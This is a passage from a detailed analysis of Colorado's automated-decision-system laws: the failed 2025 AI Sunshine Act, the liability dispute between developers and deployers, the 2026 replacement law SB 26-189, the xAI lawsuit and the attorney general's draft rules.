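Seligman spoke at a press conference for the bill on 20 August, the day before the session opened. The ACLU of Colorado quotes him as saying that automated decision systems deny opportunity, inflate rents, "jack up the price of groceries" and deny families the medical care they need. He argued that when such a system helps decide whether a person gets a job, an apartment or medical care, the person has "a right to know what sort of factors" the decision relies on. He called the bill an extremely important step but not the final word.

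These four harms are quite different from one another, and the bill would have done much more about some than others.

His argument is strongest for jobs. A rejected applicant would have learned that software was involved and could have found and corrected a false record. Disclosure helps with such errors, many of which are not discrimination. It helps less with discrimination, because a woman's list of 20 characteristics would not show her that a tool passed far more men than women. That pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. The Sunshine Act would have removed the deployer's yearly check for discrimination, but developers would still have had to analyze the risk that their systems would violate civil rights law and give deployers the analysis.

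The bill also covered medical care, under both health care and insurance. A patient whose insurer used software to refuse a treatment could have learned that the software had relied on an outdated diagnosis. But if the data were accurate and the software's decision was bad, the bill would have given the patient a limited explanation and no way to contest the refusal.

Rental software that quotes one applicant a higher rent because of her personal profile may discriminate, and the bill covered the cost of housing as well as access to it. Software that recommends higher rents for a whole building harms tenants without treating any of them differently. That is more likely to be a competition problem than discrimination, and a tenant could not detect it from a list of her own characteristics. An amendment on the first day of the session limited the bill to systems that process personal characteristics,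 which would have excluded many such programs.

Groceries were not among the eight areas covered by the bill's disclosure rules, so it would not have required a supermarket to tell a shopper that it had used her data to charge her more. Legislators had cut "essential goods or services" from the 2024 bill before passing it, and the Sunshine Act did not restore the phrase. The Sunshine Act's joint liability clause, as introduced, was not limited to the eight areas, so it might have applied to grocery pricing that already broke some other law. The first-day amendment removed that possibility.

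Pay was closer to the firm's own work. The bill applied to the terms of employment, so it would arguably have covered software that set an employee's wages. But a company like GoPuff, which classified its drivers as independent contractors, could have argued that the bill did not cover them because they were not employees.

Nina DiSalvo, Seligman's predecessor as director and by then the firm's policy director, testified for the bill on 21 August. According to The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025), she defended the list of 20 characteristics, saying there could be no transparency without such explanations. Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, called the list "technically infeasible" and especially burdensome for small businesses.

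Both had a point. A credit score built from fixed weights can easily produce such a list, and federal law has long required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A language model reading a résumé has no fixed set of characteristics to rank, so the employer could only estimate which 20 mattered most. Since December 2024, the coalition had held that a company unable to explain its decisions should not use the system.

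### Who should pay when software breaks the law

Opponents' main argument against joint liability was that it would make companies liable for things they did not control. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation testified that developers cannot control how customers customize a system, and customers do not build the underlying framework. She said each wanted responsibility for its own part. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *ACTION ALERT* (2025) added that developers don't deal with job applicants or have the data needed to tell whether a hiring decision was discriminatory. It warned that a business only 5% at fault could have to pay 100% of the damages, and that no other state had such a rule.

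Rodriguez replied that a deployer may not know everything about the system it buys, and that people would end up suing the deployer for bias the developer had built in. At the hearing he asked Adams Price, chairman of the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether the developer should be liable if a customer used an unmodified system as intended and it caused harm. Price said someone should be, but not both companies, because a developer has no relationship with the consumer and cannot see how the system is used. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* reports the exchange.

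Under Price's answer, the injured person would have to work out which company was at fault. The developer knows how the system works and the employer knows how it used the system, but she knows neither. Joint liability would have let her recover damages first and left the companies to divide the cost. They are better placed to do that because they have a contract with each other and can agree in advance to share data or costs. The ACLU of Colorado made a similar point when it argued that the bill would encourage developers to work with deployers against bias.

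The Chamber's 5% example still described a real risk. A small developer could have paid for a large customer's wrongdoing and then failed to recover the money, for example if the customer was insolvent. Public bodies were also worried. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer in the governor's technology office, testified that the provision could create "substantial legal liability" for the state if its vendors misused AI.

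Some of the opponents' objections about cost applied to SB 24-205, the law the Sunshine Act would have repealed. Jon Nordmark, co-founder of the software company Iterate.ai, said SB 24-205 forced small developers to produce large volumes of documents and explain complex systems in plain language, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of 'non-human' nature* (2025). The Sunshine Act would have removed much of this paperwork, but it would also have required individual letters to everyone affected and ended the partial exemption for small deployers.

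### How the talks collapsed

On Thursday 21 August, the Senate's business committee heard 45 witnesses on the Sunshine Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 in support (including DiSalvo), 14 who wanted amendments, three opposed and two neutral. Those asking for amendments included TechNet, the Colorado Chamber, the Colorado Technology Association and two officials from the Polis administration. The committee passed the bill four to three, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against.

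Rodriguez had already made concessions that day. The amended bill exempted developers who release all their components openly, as well as banks' anti-fraud tools, which the bankers' association had worried about in May. Public bodies would not have had to send the list of characteristics if people could get the information through an open records request. The liability clause stayed as it was.

A House committee approved HB 25B-1008 eight to five the same day, with most of the yes votes coming from Republicans. By Sunday its sponsors had removed everything except a delay to October 2026. Lindstedt argued that a special session was too short for a proper discussion.

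On Sunday afternoon, the Sunshine Act passed the Senate's appropriations committee by another four-to-three vote. This time a Democrat, Judy Amabile, voted against it. She was a sponsor of the rival bill. On the Senate floor that night, Rodriguez gave up the list of 20 characteristics. The act would instead have let people request a general description and a list of the characteristics that had influenced the decision most.

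He also introduced a new liability amendment. It would have made a developer jointly liable for violations of discrimination or consumer protection law in any of these cases:

- the deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose
- the deployer used it in a way the developer intended or reasonably anticipated
- the deployer's own data and judgment had not materially altered the output

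Industry correctly objected that this removed the misuse defense. The last condition could have covered a developer whose customer had misused an unmodified system. But the amendment was narrower than the original clause, which had applied to a violation of any law. It also partly addressed the Chamber's 5% complaint, because a company that paid the whole award could have recovered the other company's share, with a court deciding the percentages.

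The Senate adopted the amendment, and Rodriguez then withdrew it to keep negotiating. *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon) places the withdrawal on Monday, but The Sum & Substance reported it on Sunday night. FastDemocracy (2025) also records an amendment that day whose result changed from "passed" to "lost".

Democratic leaders told colleagues on Sunday night that they had the framework of a deal. The Colorado Sun described the parties as consumer advocates, some in the tech industry, and others. Wilson reports in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* that the deal would have simplified the disclosures further, let people correct their information, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability.

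By Monday morning the deal was failing, mainly over liability. Rodriguez blamed large technology companies. He told the Senate that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had reached a compromise, and that the tech industry had decided overnight it would rather go back to SB 24-205. The industry's statements partly support his account. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance said the proposed deal "fell short", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025).

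But the bill also had opponents outside the large technology companies. The Colorado Chamber, which represents businesses of many kinds, urged its members that Monday to lobby against it, so Rodriguez had the support of only some businesses at most. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* also reports a backlash from public bodies.

Simon cites an Axios Denver analysis that found more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to shape the bill, though that figure does not show how many worked for each side.

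Facing defeat in the Senate, Rodriguez replaced the whole bill on Monday 25 August with a delay to the AI Act's start date. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to two. Titone took her name off the bill in protest, saying tech companies had refused to accept any liability. On Tuesday 26 August, the House passed the delay by 48 votes to 14, and the Senate approved the House's version by 29 to three. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that all the senators who voted no, and all but two of the House members who did, were Democrats. Polis signed the bill on 28 August.

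As passed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) only replaced "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026" throughout SB 24-205, leaving the duties unchanged. The new date was probably chosen partly because the original bill's title referred to measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026". Rodriguez had also already offered a delay of about three months as part of his compromise.

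The delay gave the industry and Polis a full regular session to change the law before it took effect, which The Colorado Sun reported they had hoped for. Simon underrated this when arguing that the outcome was no victory for the industry because every protection in the 2024 law had survived.

Towards Justice lost on both of its stated aims in the session. Andrews names the firm as one of four organizations behind a joint brief that opposed delay, and it had also backed the Sunshine Act. But because that bill failed, the law kept, at least on paper, the impact assessments and human appeals that the bill's supporters had been prepared to give up.

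## The 2026 replacement law and Seligman's campaign for attorney general

After the special session, Polis moved the negotiations out of the legislature. In October 2025 he called together a working group of business, education and consumer advocates, who met in private for five months. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended creating the group, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The members included Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, and Adam Fox, deputy director of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. On 17 March 2026, Polis announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a draft.

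The draft largely favored industry in settling the liability dispute that had defeated the AI Sunshine Act. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that developers and deployers would each be liable for their own share of the fault. People would get a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Furman was particularly pleased with the liability terms and the absence of a private right of action.

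Businesses had argued that SB 24-205 required disclosures so detailed that AI developers would leave the state. Critics also blamed the law for slowing growth, citing Palantir's decision in February 2026 to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. This is weak evidence, because the law had not taken effect and The Sum & Substance does not quote Palantir giving it as a reason. The objection to unlimited appeals was stronger. Some companies and schools warned that appeals would occupy most of their staff, and an employer that hired one of 400 applicants could have faced 399 requests for human review.

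### The xAI lawsuit and the vote

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block SB 24-205. It argued that parts of the law, particularly those on algorithmic discrimination, violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case against the state.

A federal judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing SB 24-205 on 27 April. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, says the order applied while the case was pending, whereas The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) calls it a 14-day stay that both sides had agreed to. Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. His assurance mattered to companies because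 the law was due to take effect on 30 June and its replacement would not take effect until January.

Under the agreement, xAI has 28 days after the state finalizes rules for the old law or any replacement to request a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement during the case. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the litigation was continuing in early October. The court may have little left to decide, since EPIC pointed out that SB 26-189 removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged. The First Amendment claim perhaps has the better chance of surviving, because the new law still requires companies to disclose information to people.

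Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, 12 days before the session ended. He said it was 98% the working group's text. His main change was to the right to cure, which lets a company fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Rodriguez cut the cure period from the draft's 90 days to 60 and made the right expire in 2030, calling the longer version a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Adam Burrows of the investment firm Range Ventures objected that a start-up founded later would need the same chance to learn the rules.

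Rodriguez was openly unhappy with his own bill. He told senators that technology companies' "massive amounts of money" had doomed the 2024 law, and that the replacement was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He was right about testing, but the bill included some requirements, including rights to correct data and ask for a human review. He also said the bill reflected the Trump administration's different approach to regulating AI.

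The Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to one on 7 May, and the House by 57 to six on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill two days later.

### Where Towards Justice stood

Towards Justice sought amendments to SB 26-189 when the Senate's business committee heard the bill on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists Nina DiSalvo, Towards Justice's policy director, among the ten witnesses who testified "to amend the bill". Twelve witnesses supported the bill, one was neutral and nobody opposed it.

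The summary does not list the changes DiSalvo wanted, and witnesses with very different views testified to amend the bill. Furman also did so, although she had helped negotiate the draft and thought the bill was probably as strong as it could be.

Towards Justice's *New Organization Will Protect Everyday Coloradans from Tech Overreach* (2026) announced that the firm and 15 other groups had formed the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology. The alliance called for people to know when AI affects important decisions, to be able to challenge the results, and to "have recourse when companies cause harm". These demands were vaguer than the coalition's in December 2024 and did not include a ban on discriminatory systems or an explicit right to sue.

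Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, speaking for the alliance on 1 May, was "cautiously optimistic" about the compromise. At the hearing, five alliance members, including the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Education Association, supported the bill, while three others, Towards Justice, the Women's Foundation of Colorado and a communications workers' local, asked for amendments. Towards Justice had probably accepted the compromise as a starting point but wanted more from it than some of its partners did.

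### What SB 26-189 requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers an automated decision system only if the system "materially influences" a consequential decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. SB 24-205 had covered a factor merely "capable of altering" an outcome, so industry won a change it had sought since 2024. But because the new law explicitly mentions rankings and scores, an employer would find it hard to claim that they never meet this test.

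The 2026 law drops legal services from the covered areas. Its employment provisions apply to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so they, like the AI Sunshine Act, might not protect a GoPuff driver.

A deployer must notify people before using a covered system, but a prominent public notice, such as a link on a job application page, is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can then correct inaccurate facts, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

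This exception could have mattered to Elsie Campo if an AI system had produced the "High Risk Residential Facility" label in her background report. She could have disputed whether she had lived there, but the company could have answered that "high risk" was an opinion.

The 2026 law defines the right to human review more clearly than the 2024 law did. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. But the employer can refuse if review is not commercially reasonable. An employer that bought software to avoid reading 360 applications could argue that having to read them on appeal would defeat the software's purpose.

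The law has no exemption for small businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but it has large exemptions for health care and insurance. Colorado hospitals and clinics covered by the federal health privacy law generally need only tell patients that they use advanced technologies, although fuller duties apply to hiring and to decisions about financial assistance. Insurers subject to the state's separate insurance statute are treated as complying with the law in their insurance business. A patient whose insurer used software to refuse treatment, one of the harms Seligman described in August 2025, would therefore usually get no explanation under this law. The law still does not cover grocery prices.

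### Who can sue, and whom

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering every employer, landlord and lender in the state that uses such systems, particularly since Weiser had warned that the old law would be hard to enforce.

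SB 26-189 creates no private right of action, but it affects lawsuits that people can already bring. Under the law, developers as well as deployers may be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws for decisions their systems materially influenced. This could help a firm like Towards Justice by making it harder for a developer to argue that only the employer had discriminated. But the developer is not liable under this provision if the employer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to.

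The court divides damages according to fault. Suppose a woman wins $100,000 because a screening tool unlawfully excluded women, and the court finds the employer 60% at fault and the developer 40%. If the employer is bankrupt, she will generally get only $40,000. Under the AI Sunshine Act as introduced, she could have collected the whole amount from the developer.

The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without this rule, a developer could have required every customer to reimburse it for damages, leaving it little financial reason to prevent bias. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

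### One applicant under three texts

Suppose a woman is one of the 360 applicants whose applications nobody read. The software gave her a low score partly because a record wrongly showed that a previous employer had fired her. It passed 50% of men and 35% of women. The table shows what she would have received from a large employer under the 2024 law or under the AI Sunshine Act as introduced, and what she would receive under the 2026 law before any rules add to it.

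| | SB 24-205 | AI Sunshine Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A description of the system and its purpose | The developer, product and version, and when the employer would use it | A notice that the employer uses such a system, which can be a public posting |
| After the rejection | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the types and sources of data | The 20 most influential characteristics, and the types and sources of data | The system's role, with its name, developer and data sources on request |
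| The faulty record | She could correct it | She could correct it | She can correct it |
| Human review | If technically feasible | None | If commercially reasonable |
| Search for bias | Yearly check by the employer | Risk analysis by the developer | None |
| Damages if she proved discrimination | Left to existing law | All from either company | From each company by its share of fault |

SB 24-205 would have helped her most with the faulty record. The employer would have had to tell her the main reasons it rejected her, so she would probably have learned that her work history counted against her. She could have corrected the record and appealed. The Sunshine Act might also have pointed her to her work history, but it offered no appeal. Under SB 26-189, she has to ask for the types and sources of data and work out which record is wrong. Even then, she may not get a review if the employer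 considers one commercially unreasonable.

None of the three texts would have shown her the gap between men and women. Under the 2024 law, the employer might at least have found it in its yearly check. SB 26-189 requires nobody to look for such gaps, which is its most serious weakness as an anti-discrimination law. A developer must disclose the risks it knows about but has no duty to test for others.

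The law came closest to meeting the coalition's December 2024 demands on rulemaking. It kept the attorney general's power to write rules and required the office to issue rules on explanations and individual rights. It also removed the rebuttable presumption and the exemption for small deployers, both of which the coalition had criticized. But it removed the presumption only because it removed the duty of care, and companies of every size now have much lighter obligations.

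The replacement law kept weaker versions of the notices and the human review. Companies can still withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so. The coalition did not get impact assessments, tests of whether a system works, a ban on discriminatory systems, or the right of consumers and district attorneys to go to court.

### The fight over the rules

Weiser's department published draft rules on 11 August 2026. They would require deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). This would restore a requirement that the statute had left out.

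The Colorado Department of Law also asked for comments on two definitions of "materially influence", set out in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). This revived the argument over which systems the law should cover. Standard 1 would exclude only outputs with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect, and an output would not count as trivial just because other factors mattered more. Standard 2 would exclude any output that was not a "substantial factor", so it could exclude one that played a significantly smaller role than other information.

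Both standards presume that a score influenced a decision if the score was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen applications, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this presumption. Under Standard 2, it would be relevant that a knowledgeable person with authority over the decision independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result.

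The choice of standard makes little difference for the 360 applicants whose applications nobody read, because the employer can't point to an independent review. It matters more for someone ranked 38th, whose application the recruiter read and turned down. Under Standard 1, she would probably be entitled to an explanation if the recruiter had seen her rank before deciding. Under Standard 2, the employer could say that the recruiter had relied on her résumé. This is close to the defense the coalition had feared since 2024, although the employer would need evidence of a real review, not just a human signature.

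The department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but asked the department to drop the part of the presumption that depends on a matching outcome. He argued that it "conflates correlation with causation", since a careful reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but the employer can prove an independent review from its own records, which the applicant cannot access.

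Crenshaw also objected to a rule requiring deployers to name their data sources, including particular data brokers, courts and former employers. He wanted them to disclose only categories, such as "public records", because tracing every source through a chain of vendors may be impossible. But if the employer tells the woman with the faulty record only that it used public records, she will not know whom to ask for a correction.

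Another disputed rule would let her see her final score, though she could not correct it. The Chamber feared that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a company's model operates.

At the hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other business groups complained that the proposed rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. EPIC, which filed comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the proposed rules a positive step. But its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

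The law gives the attorney general until 1 January 2027 to adopt the required rules. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, wrote that the law would take effect on that date only if the attorney general had finished the rules, but the statute contains no such condition.

### The attorney general's race

The attorney general writes the rules, decides whether a violation is curable and chooses which companies to sue. Seligman was running for that office when he spoke in favor of the AI Sunshine Act in August 2025, so his argument for disclosure was also a candidate's position. He supported requiring more of deployers than Weiser had suggested that May.

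Seligman lost the Democratic primary to Jena Griswold on 30 June 2026, six weeks before the department published its draft rules. Had he won the general election, he could have brought the enforcement cases that SB 26-189 bars private firms like his from bringing. He could also have proposed replacing Standard 2 with Standard 1, since the law lets the attorney general adopt further rules on what "materially influence" means.

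Weiser cannot run again because of term limits, and he leaves office days after the law takes effect. He has told companies that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. The US Chamber complained that this promise would not bind future enforcement decisions, and his successor will make nearly all of them.
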